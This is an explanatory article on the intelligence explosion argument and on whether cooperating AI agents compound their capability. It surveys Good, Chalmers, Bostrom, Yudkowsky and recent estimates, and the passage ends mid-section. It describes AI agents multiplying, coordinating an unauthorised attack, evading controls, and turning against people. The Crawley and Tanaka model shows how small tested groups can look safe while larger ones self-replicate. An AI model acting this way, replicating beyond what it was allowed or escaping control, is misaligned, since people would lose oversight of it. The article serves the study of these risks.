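# The intelligence explosion argument and the claim that cooperating AI agents compound their capability

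## What the argument claims

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems improving AI. At present, people build these systems with growing help from the systems themselves. If AI could do all of this work, each generation might design a more capable one that is also better at designing AI. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Those who expect it to be fast think machines could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within years, or even months.

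A related argument is that a large enough group of AI systems might reach overwhelming capability even if no member of it were remarkable. Developers can copy a system as often as their hardware allows, and the copies can work together. The group's gains would compound because its members would achieve more together than apart, and would use what they achieved to become more numerous or more able.

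Some critics think AI research gets harder too quickly for progress to keep speeding up. Others accept fast progress but expect power to stay spread across many systems and owners that limit one another.

### Good, Vinge and the word "singularity"

The classic statement of the argument is in the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many later authors date it to 1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to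 keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and to a description by Good in 1959.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion mainly through Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught in a university mathematics department. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that minds greater than human would drive progress much faster, partly by creating still greater minds even more quickly. At that point, "our models must be discarded". Vinge noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in the 1950s, though apparently about ordinary technical progress. Vinge also suggested that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity, an idea that anticipates the argument from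 cooperation.

As the term "singularity" spread, it gained new meanings, and Sandberg (2009) counted nine in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. One is accelerating technological change, the sense most familiar to readers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Another is Vinge's, in which change is so rapid, or minds so far above ours, that nobody can foresee what comes next. The mathematical meaning is much stricter, since it requires some quantity to approach infinity at a finite date. Chalmers (2010) quotes an example in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the argument. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work by its designers, and the designers are themselves computer programs. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so an infinite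 number of doublings would fit within that time.

Mixing these meanings produces contradictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), pointed out that extending today's smooth growth curves to 2099 contradicts the claim that the future is unpredictable. Few people defend the infinite version. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity; researchers who use such equations typically expect them to stop fitting the world before the critical date.

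Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. A few economists reserve the term for progress that approaches infinity, but the broader definition suits this dispute better. If ten years of progress arrived in one, governments and rival companies would face much the same problem regardless of how fast progress continued afterwards.

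### The five premises

The argument depends on how developers train and run AI models. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over a very large quantity of data, and the computing power this takes is called training compute. Running the finished model also takes computing power, called inference compute, and each separate running process is a copy, or instance, of the model. An AI agent is a system that makes plans and takes actions in pursuit of a goal, whereas a simpler program only returns an answer. Developers train a model once and can then run as many copies as their inference compute supports, so halving the compute each copy needs doubles the number of agents the same hardware can run.

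In its full form the argument has five premises:

1. AI comes to do AI research as well as people do.
2. The returns to that research are high enough for progress to accelerate.
3. Cooperating agents achieve more as their number grows, and their gains produce more agents or better ones.
4. The agents act toward a common aim.
5. The resulting capability outruns all resistance.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the first premise in a usable form, which is that AI can make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. The cost condition matters because a system that matched a good researcher but cost a thousand times her salary to run would add little research capacity. The premise is about what AI can do rather than whether it is used, since a company might own such a system and still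 employ people because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

Good went straight from the first premise to the explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that this step fails if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds the research back, so the argument needs a separate premise about the returns to research. Economists would state that premise using an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If a one per cent rise in the efficiency of AI software makes further improvements arrive more than one per cent faster, with no added human labour or hardware, then the percentage growth rate rises as the software gets better, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. At exactly one per cent, growth is steady and exponential. Below one per cent, the software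 still improves, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

The third premise contains two claims, one about a group's size and one about how the group uses its gains. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three ways gains could feed back into more or better AI: better software, better chip designs, and more chips. Software is the quickest because developers only need to train a new model, while making more chips requires new factories.

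The fourth premise is separate because agents can cooperate without sharing a goal. Traders in a market cooperate and make one another richer, but the market as a whole has no goal. A million AI agents working for a million different customers could likewise form a very productive economy without ever acting as one agent. The argument requires the agents to direct their joint capability at the same goal, either because they are copies with the same instructions or because a shared goal emerges among them. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes the second possibility, in which several simpler systems inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose capabilities and goals differ from those of any member.

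The last premise requires the leader to be far enough ahead to defeat the combined efforts of others to stop it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. An AI system could be far more capable than anything that exists today and still not dominate anyone if rival systems were nearly as good. Chan and colleagues describe one way to gain such an advantage, in which a state uses an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

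### Two meanings of "compound"

People who claim that the gains of cooperating agents compound may mean that a group achieves more than its members would separately, or that the group uses its gains to produce further gains. Either can be true without the other.

Suppose that one agent alone produces one unit of work, and that a group's output equals the number of agents raised to some power. That power is the elasticity of output with respect to the number of agents, so at a power of 0.7, one per cent more agents produce about 0.7 per cent more work. At that power, 100 agents produce only about 25 units because they get in one another's way, perhaps by repeating the same experiments. At a power of 1 they produce 100 units, the same as they would separately. At 1.2 they produce about 251. The extra 151 or so units are the group gain, the amount by which joint output exceeds the sum of what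 the members would produce alone.

A group can look impressive without any such gain. *Superminds Test* (2026), a paper on large societies of AI agents, adopts the common definition of collective intelligence, which requires only that a group outdo its best single member. The 100 agents at a power of 0.7 pass that test easily, with 25 units against one, although they waste most of their effort. The paper also notes that agents remain separate if they never read one another's work, however capable each of them is. Adding members therefore creates a group gain only if the members exchange something useful.

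The other meaning is growth through reinvestment, as with compound interest. Yudkowsky uses the term "cognitive reinvestment" in a chapter heading of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. If 100 agents with no group gain use their work to increase their number by 10 per cent every round, there are about 985 of them after 24 rounds, and output has grown almost tenfold. Even a wasteful group can compound in this sense. With the same growth in numbers and a power of 0.7, output still rises about fivefold. A group of 100 that gets the full gain at a power of 1.2 but reinvests nothing does not compound in this sense, because it produces 251 units in every round.

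Neither sense amounts to an intelligence explosion, which requires the percentage growth rate to rise. Growth of 10 per cent a round is exponential, like money in a savings account, but the rate stays constant. Suppose instead that each round's rate is a tenth higher than the last, so the group grows by 10 per cent, then 11 per cent, then 12.1 per cent. After 24 rounds the same 100 agents have multiplied more than 1,300 times over, compared with just under ten times at the constant rate. Whether anything could raise the rate in this way depends on the returns to AI research and on what extra agents add, neither of which can be determined from this arithmetic.

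Ord calls the time it takes to complete one round of AI improving AI the generation time. Twenty-four rounds take two years if each lasts a month, and 48 years if each lasts two years, as might happen if every round had to wait for a new chip factory. Estimating how fast a group improves therefore requires knowing how long a round lasts as well as how much the group gains per round.

### Who accepts which premise

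Four positions on the argument recur in the literature. The table shows which of the five premises their holders accept and which they deny.

| Position | AI matches human researchers | Returns let progress accelerate | Groups gain and reinvest | Common aim | Outruns all resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion is likely | Accept | Accept | Need only the reinvestment | Usually assume it | Accept, as a danger |
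| Cooperating agents compound | Accept | Can do without it | Accept both parts | Accept | Accept |
| Research has diminishing returns | Grant it for argument's sake | Deny | Doubt that reinvestment keeps paying | Leave open | See no route to it |
| Power stays divided | Can accept | Can accept | Can accept | Deny | Deny |

Good, Chalmers and others who expect an intelligence explosion do not need the claim that cooperating agents compound their capability. Their reasoning applies to a single machine that designs its successor, and to many copies that partly duplicate one another's work, as long as better AI keeps leading to better AI. A common aim is easy to assume for one system but harder to assume when many agents do the research. Proponents also differ over how certain the last step, a decisive lead, is. Chan and colleagues say that such a lead could happen, but that the spread of technology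 to rivals might preserve existing checks on power.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, lists large collectives of agents and recursive improvement as separate pathways to superintelligence, though it allows that both could operate at once. On the collective pathway, research could be slow and each agent could stay as capable as it is now, if enough agents worked together well enough. This argument fails if adding agents stops making the group more capable, or if the agents don't pursue the same goal.

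Among the argument's critics, the philosopher David Thorstad most clearly disputes its assumption about the returns to research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) accepts that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that machines may approach the human level, but denies that their intelligence would keep growing at the rate an explosion requires. His view allows for a brief spurt of growth. According to *Summary*, Harris's digest of the paper, Thorstad objects that Chalmers's examples show intelligence producing large gains only at particular moments, while an explosion requires those gains to continue through many rounds. Thorstad's position implies nothing about whether AI agents would share an aim, but if he is right, the rapid growth that would make that question urgent will not occur.

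Someone who expects power to stay divided can accept nearly all the rest of the intelligence explosion argument. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one entity or small group advances rapidly alone, from a global one, in which the whole economy advances together. In the global case, AI may do research, progress may accelerate and groups may gain from cooperation, but the gains go to many owners whose agents serve different ends, and when one side improves, another improves comparably. Someone who expects this outcome then disagrees with believers in an explosion about who holds the new capability and how far ahead they get before others catch up.

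## The case for an intelligence explosion

Good made the case for an intelligence explosion in three sentences. Chalmers restated it as a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were more concerned with how fast the process would run and what evidence there could be about it in advance.

### Chalmers's steps from AI to AI++

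Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI", in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
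4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers cautiously defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. In 2010, he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

Chalmers offers two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, and engineers who can plan ahead ought to produce it much faster. Since Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, someone who doubts that a simulated brain would be conscious can still accept the premise.

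The second premise requires that people build the first AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that yields more intelligent systems when they improve it. Brain simulation may not qualify, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably qualifies, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. To reject this premise, a critic would have to hold that intelligence peaks at about the human level or that human ingenuity happens to reach its limit at that level, and Chalmers finds neither very plausible.

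The explosion comes in the third premise, which Chalmers supports with Good's reasoning that a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines than people can. Since people built that machine, it could design one more intelligent than itself, which could design a better one in turn. Chalmers treats this as a mathematical induction, arguing that if there is a first such machine and each one can produce a significantly more intelligent successor, the series eventually reaches AI++.

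The argument depends on the word "significantly". Chalmers imagines a 10 per cent increase in intelligence in one generation, followed by 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than its designer, as Good expected, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. With a steady 10 per cent increase per generation, it would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations. Good overlooks the difference between these two series when he writes "unquestionably". He had a reason to expect each machine to be better than the last, but no reason to expect the improvements to stay large.

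Chalmers fills the gap with his proportionality thesis, which holds that a rise in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could then build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. For the argument to work, the thesis has to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

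Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument and suggests that denying it may be an opponent's best option. An opponent could argue that intelligence has a ceiling, that returns diminish, or that more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached a ceiling. Against diminishing returns, he argues that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing helped to create the computer, while the average person creates nothing of comparable importance. This example is weak support for a claim about dozens of successive generations. Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered, and Thorstad objects that gains of this kind need not continue.

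The thesis also means little until people agree on how to measure intelligence, because a series that rises by a constant percentage on one scale rises by shrinking percentages on a logarithmic version of that scale. Chalmers therefore offers a version that needs no general measure of intelligence. It requires some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of that ability. Other abilities grow along with it only if they are sufficiently correlated with it, or with the ability to create systems that have them. He thinks this is more likely for science than for happiness.

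Proportionality also doesn't determine how long each generation takes. Chalmers argues that the process would be fast because he also assumes that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain and would therefore finish each generation sooner.

Every step of the argument comes with the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. War, an energy shortage or a decision not to proceed could each be a defeater. Diminishing returns do not count, because they would mean that the systems lacked the ability. If anything that prevented an explosion counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be only that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it.

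Chalmers considers a lack of will the most likely defeater. Governments might ban the research, or AI+ systems might decide that creating their own successors was against their interests. Cadets and staff at West Point, the United States military academy, told Chalmers they thought their government would not impose a ban, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. He agrees that one AI+ system determined to build greater ones would be enough to overcome any reluctance if it came first, but earlier AI+ systems might be able to control one that came later.

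### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes the speed of the process as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement requires. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without assumptions about how the two quantities will change.

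Bostrom expects optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving an AI, to rise steeply. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter of his book, the rise comes at a "crossover", when the AI itself begins to supply much of that effort. Each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next. Bostrom thinks this alone could take a system from human level to superintelligence within months or years, or even faster.

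He also gives several reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. A system might lack just one important idea and jump past human level when somebody found it. There might be a "hardware overhang", with enough computers already in existence to run the right software very fast or in many copies once it is developed. There might also be a "content overhang", a store of human writing that a machine could absorb as soon as it learned to read well. In a comment on the *Superintelligence 6* guide, one reader objected that both overhangs were probably used up already and were one-off gains anyway. The objection has since gained support in the case of writing, because developers have trained language models on much of the public internet, leaving less for a future system to absorb that its predecessors had not.

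An AI's rate of improvement depends heavily on recalcitrance. Suppose the AI now supplies all the effort, so that optimisation power equals its intelligence. If both start at 1 and recalcitrance starts at 10, intelligence initially rises by 0.1 a month.

| Recalcitrance | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 2 to 4 | Time from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 6.9 months | 6.9 months | 46 months |
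| Rises as fast as power | 10 months | 20 months | 990 months |
| Halves whenever power doubles | 5 months | 2.5 months | 9.9 months |

If recalcitrance is constant, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as power, the two cancel out. The AI still improves itself in every round, but its intelligence rises by a constant 0.1 a month and takes more than 82 years to reach 100, so there is no explosion.

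In the last row, intelligence would become infinite after ten months, so the equation must stop describing reality before then. This is the only row in which the percentage growth rate rises. Constant recalcitrance would still bring enormous change within a few years, but the percentage growth rate rises only if recalcitrance falls or effort grows faster than the AI's intelligence, perhaps because the AI acquires more hardware.

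Bostrom concludes that a fast or medium-speed transition is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one. The guide sets out his argument in formal steps and expresses doubt that it works. The argument is weakest on how long improvement would stay easy. A missing idea or an overhang might make improvement easy around human level, but neither gives much reason to expect it to stay easy after many rounds.

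### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, analyzes the problem in terms of returns on investment. An AI can use its thinking to obtain more computing power or to improve its own algorithms, and either lets it do more thinking. The outcome depends on how much additional thinking each investment makes possible.

To illustrate this, he describes the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team assembled in a Chicago rackets court in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction could not sustain itself if k was below one, and it grew exponentially if k was above one. Fermi's pile reached a k of only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons still doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later.

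The growth was that slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them k would have been less than one. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, an AI that rewrites its own software can quickly use each improvement to make more, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and he notes one large difference, which is that an AI, unlike uranium, might try to get around the controls that hold it back.

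He sketches three outcomes. In a "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more effort, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. In a "combustion", returns are just high enough to sustain growth, and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. He associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would double in a month to a year. In an "explosion", returns are high and delays are short, so one system may improve enormously before it needs any new factories.

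Yudkowsky's main evidence against a fizzle is human evolution. By his dates, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each advance in intelligence had been far harder than the one before, the second interval should have been much longer. He concedes that the gap between two named fossils does not measure how much intelligence increased, but brain size, tools and other traces also seem to him to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace.

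Another argument comes from the evolution of the human brain, which uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had soon stopped being useful, a mutation that made brains more efficient should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Instead, brains grew over human evolution to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better mental "algorithms" made additional brain tissue more valuable. Because a fourfold increase was enough to produce human intelligence, he also doubts that every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

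One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger once our ancestors competed mainly by being clever, which would have hidden diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answers with population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a species, and in a population of 100,000 it needs 768 generations to do so. Mutations with much smaller advantages usually disappear. Each successful mutation must therefore have raised fitness substantially, or the evolution of the brain would have stalled. But this argument establishes returns in fitness, which can differ from returns in thinking ability. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if everyone wanted the cleverest mate, a tiny mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive one.

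Yudkowsky then argues that an AI that designs its successors becomes a better designer with each generation, whereas natural selection improved brains from outside and did not get better at designing them. If steady pressure from natural selection produced steady progress, pressure that grows with each success should produce accelerating progress. He adds that engineers can plan ahead, so the same improvements should generally be easier for them than they were for evolution.

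Yudkowsky's evolutionary evidence, even if it is all sound, concerns the climb from apes to people, and an explosion would need high returns well beyond that point. He sees no reason why the difficulty should increase sharply just above human level. That is a fair reply to someone who insists that it will, but it does not show how difficult further progress would be. Part of the human advantage may also be impossible to repeat, because language and writing let people build on one another's knowledge, and a species acquires that ability only once. Yudkowsky suggests that machines might make another such leap by copying whole skills from one mind to another, which people cannot do.

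Yudkowsky also discusses computer chess, where the evidence is mixed. The program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202, against roughly 2,700 for IBM's Deep Blue, while using about a fifth of the computing power, so better software clearly made a great difference. But with the software held fixed, each equal gain in rating required multiplying the computing power. Yudkowsky does not think any single historical curve can settle the matter, and he calls for formal models that could be checked against all the evidence together.

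He also thinks Good demanded too much of the first machine. It only has to be good enough at improving AI, not better than people at everything. He guesses that an explosion would require much more than a better optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster), but considerably less than a fast artificial von Neumann. This makes the starting point easier to reach, though an AI that got there would still need high returns to go further.

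### The case in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now pursue something close to that narrower target, concentrating on systems that can write software and do AI research. Recent versions of the argument therefore start from measured trends in AI rather than an imagined ultraintelligent machine.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress within a few years. They note that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive work. AI contributes little at first, so its rapid growth has little effect on the total. Once its contribution rivals that of humans, the total starts to grow at roughly the same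 rate as AI's contribution.

Their argument depends less on the proportionality thesis than Chalmers's does, because much of the growth comes from companies buying more hardware and running more copies. It holds only if those trends continue until AI can do research well and the extra research produces discoveries at a reasonable rate. Ord, also writing for Forethought, makes the assumption about returns explicit by letting the speed of improvement rise faster or slower than capability.

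Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. It also says that the length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. If that continues, Anthropic expects that in 2027 AI systems could do work that takes a person weeks.

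These figures make it much easier to believe that AI will match human researchers than it was when Chalmers wrote. But they come from a company describing its own product, and writing code is only part of research, which also involves choosing what to try and judging the results. The figures also don't measure the returns, since Claude could write all of Anthropic's code even if each new model took more work to improve than the last.

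## The case that cooperating agents compound

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on each generation of AI being more capable than the last, but the argument from cooperation could succeed even if AI levelled off at about the ability of a competent professional. An aircraft manufacturer is mostly made up of such people, and together they build airliners that none of them could build alone. AI agents might form groups far larger and better coordinated than any manufacturer, and those groups could use what they produced to add members.

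### Collective superintelligence

Bostrom uses the term collective superintelligence for a system of many lesser minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of any present mind or organisation. This is a high standard because the system must outperform companies, governments and whole scientific fields. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that corporations are the closest existing thing to a collective superintelligence, but that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than present human groups. He sets the standard at the level of the early twenty-first century because humanity's collective intelligence has already grown enormously since prehistory.

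According to *Superintelligence 5*, an earlier part of the online guide to his book, Bostrom contrasts collective superintelligence with two other forms. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence does things that people cannot, just as people do things that other animals cannot. A collective is best at work that its members can divide up and do at the same time, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the others. A large enough group of ordinary AI researchers might therefore invent a better kind of mind, and the argument from cooperation would then become the argument for an intelligence explosion.

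The guide gives less weight to the number of agents alone. A person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner. The guide suggests that a single fast mind could do almost anything a comparable collective could, because the collective has to divide the task and spend time communicating. Organisations also tend to be slow. A shop assistant can react to a theft at once, but the company that owns the shop may need months to change its procedures.

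In the guide's comments, one reader claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed poor organisation, arguing that scientists cannot absorb most of what their colleagues publish. The analysis behind the claim was unpublished, and another reader thought the decline occurred because earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. But if organisation is the main obstacle, the record of human groups may not be a good predictor of how groups of AI agents would perform, because agents could share what they learn in ways that people cannot.

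### What AI groups could do that human groups cannot

The most obvious advantage is copying. A company that has trained one excellent engineer needs years to train another. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory, so each copy starts with everything the original had learned. Developers can also pause copies and restart them later. If a project needed 10,000 specialists in one field, its managers could train one AI system, copy it, and stop the copies when the work was done.

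Identical copies can also learn together. When copies share the same weights (the numbers inside a model), developers can work out how each copy's experience should change those weights, average the changes, and apply the result to every copy. People, by contrast, have to describe what they have learned and hope the listener understands. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn which decisions caused the result.

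AI agents can also communicate much faster than people. Current language models can read several books in seconds. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because nobody can talk to every employee, but an AI chief executive might come close to doing so. Genewein and colleagues think this could make central planning practical for much larger groups, though they also describe AI economies in which agents coordinate through prices and auctions instead.

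Agents can also pool their discoveries. A proof, a program or a note about a failed experiment saves work for anyone who can find and use it later. In a group with a shared memory, every member could use a result as soon as one member recorded it. Copying a discovery takes almost no effort, so its value to the group grows with the number of agents that have a use for it.

These advantages make groups of agents easier to enlarge and coordinate, but they don't guarantee that a group will do better than a single agent. Human teams are strong largely because their members know different things. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that present AI groups benefit mostly from doing tasks in parallel, and that their "specialists" are often one general model with different instructions. They consider it an open question whether near-identical copies can achieve what a varied team can.

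They nevertheless think groups of AIs might overcome a limit on individual models. Today's models learn mainly from human concepts and may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw data. Even if that kept each model near human level, larger groups and faster hardware might still raise the models' joint ability far above it.

Genewein and colleagues also describe how a group could reinvest its gains, a process they call cooperative recursive self-improvement. Members divide the work and specialise, which saves resources. The savings support more members, and a larger group can specialise more finely. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from enlarging a group with fixed resources, where coordination eventually takes more of them. Their example is Albert Einstein, who could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. They believe this process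 contributed greatly to humanity's collective abilities, but they don't know whether it will matter much for AI.

### How many copies there could be

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky made a simple estimate of how large such a group could be. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he asked how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run with the computing power used to train it.

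Karnofsky measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. He assumed that training the AI would take 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the developer could run about 317 million copies for a year. That is roughly 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than 1,000 times the number of people who worked for Google or Intel.

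Karnofsky used the estimate to argue that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. A population comparable in size to humanity, with skills like those of well-paid scientists and engineers, would be a serious opponent if it turned against people. It could also grow, because its earnings could pay for more hardware and its research could allow the same hardware to run more copies. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the agents would act together but did not argue that they would, so the estimate supports the claim about their numbers but not the claim that they would share an aim.

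The figures came from a scenario in which human-level AI arrives around 2036, after many more years of computing growth. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since described millions of copies, based on the projected size of computing clusters around 2027. An earlier arrival implies fewer copies. If training took 10^28 FLOP and the compute needed to run each copy stayed the same, Karnofsky's method would give about 3.2 million copies running for a year.

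But Amodei also expects each copy to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million such copies would do the work of 10 million to 100 million running at human speed, provided they did not have to wait for experiments or slow software. On the most favourable assumptions, a few million fast copies could match Karnofsky's several hundred million.

Karnofsky's assumption about how much computing power each copy needs looks less secure. Developers now get better results by having models reason at length before they answer, which uses more computing power per answer. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might need much more to run. If a copy that could do a professional's job needed 100 times the computing power Karnofsky assumed, his estimate of 317 million copies would fall to about 3.2 million.

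The cost of running AI at a given level of ability also falls quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively by their account, that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. A budget that paid for one million agents would then pay for 256 million of the same agents four years later. They also estimate that better hardware, rising investment and more efficient algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run about 10 billion AI instances for every one they can run today.

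Nobody can predict from these figures how many capable agents there will be in a given year, because plausible assumptions give answers that differ a hundredfold. The estimates support the weaker claim that a small population could become very large within a few years. The agents' owners might not want as many copies as possible. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, Shulman observes that developers can also use extra computing power to train larger AIs, which brings greater gains than running a second copy.

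### Crawley and Tanaka's model

Karnofsky's estimate gives the size of a population but doesn't show how its growth would depend on cooperation. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) use a model from biology to address this. The ecologists Allee and Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. In some species this effect is so strong that a small population dies out while a large one grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka ask whether a population of AI agents that tries to add members could behave the same way. This question became more pressing after OpenAI's agents coordinated an unauthorised attack in July 2026.

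Time in the model passes in rounds. In every round, agents attempt to add members to the population, and some existing members drop out. The model needs three quantities:

- q is the chance that an agent working alone succeeds in a round.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of new agents that a success adds for each member taking part.
- μ (mu) is the share of existing agents that the population loses in a round.

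If N agents all work alone, they add κ × N × q members per round on average and lose μ × N. The population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, each agent must succeed more than 20 per cent of the time for the population to grow. At a success rate of 10 per cent, 100 agents add five members per round and lose ten, while 10,000 agents add 500 and lose 1,000. Both populations shrink at the same percentage rate, so starting with more agents does not prevent the decline.

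Crawley and Tanaka then let the agents work together on one attempt per round. The chance of success is now p(N), which rises with the size of the group, and a success adds κ new agents for every member. The average change in a round is:

N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

The group grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. p(N) may be below that level for a small group and above it for a large one, even if the agents in both are identical.

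To find out how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the number of paths by a branching factor, B, so the work grows exponentially with the depth of the search. They assume that each small increase in depth resolves the same proportion of the cases that would otherwise fail, at a rate ρ (rho). They also assume that the group's useful work is proportional to its size, so 200 agents do exactly twice as much as 100. Together these assumptions give:

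p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−g)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group that researchers have already tested, and N_ref is the size of that group. The collaboration gain, g, equals ρ divided by the natural logarithm of B. It determines how fast the chance of failure falls as the group grows, since doubling the group multiplies that chance by 2^(−g). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ, which they call p_crit, gives the critical size:

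N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − p_crit))^(1/g)

In the worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10 per cent. The group needs a rate of 20 per cent to grow, and g is 0.035. The fraction is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising 1.125 to the power of 1/0.035 (about 28.6) gives about 28.9, and multiplying that by 16 gives a critical size of about 463 agents.

Cooperation is quite weak in this example. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent, so the success rate rises from 10 per cent with 16 agents to 12.2 per cent with 32 and 14.3 per cent with 64. Reaching 20 per cent takes nearly five doublings. The laboratory would watch its 16 agents dwindle and might conclude that the model was safe, although 500 copies of the same model would be expected to multiply.

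### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold appears even though the agents' pooled work is only additive. A group of 464 does exactly as much useful work as 29 separate groups of 16. This might mean that the model involves no group gain and that reinvestment alone produces the threshold.

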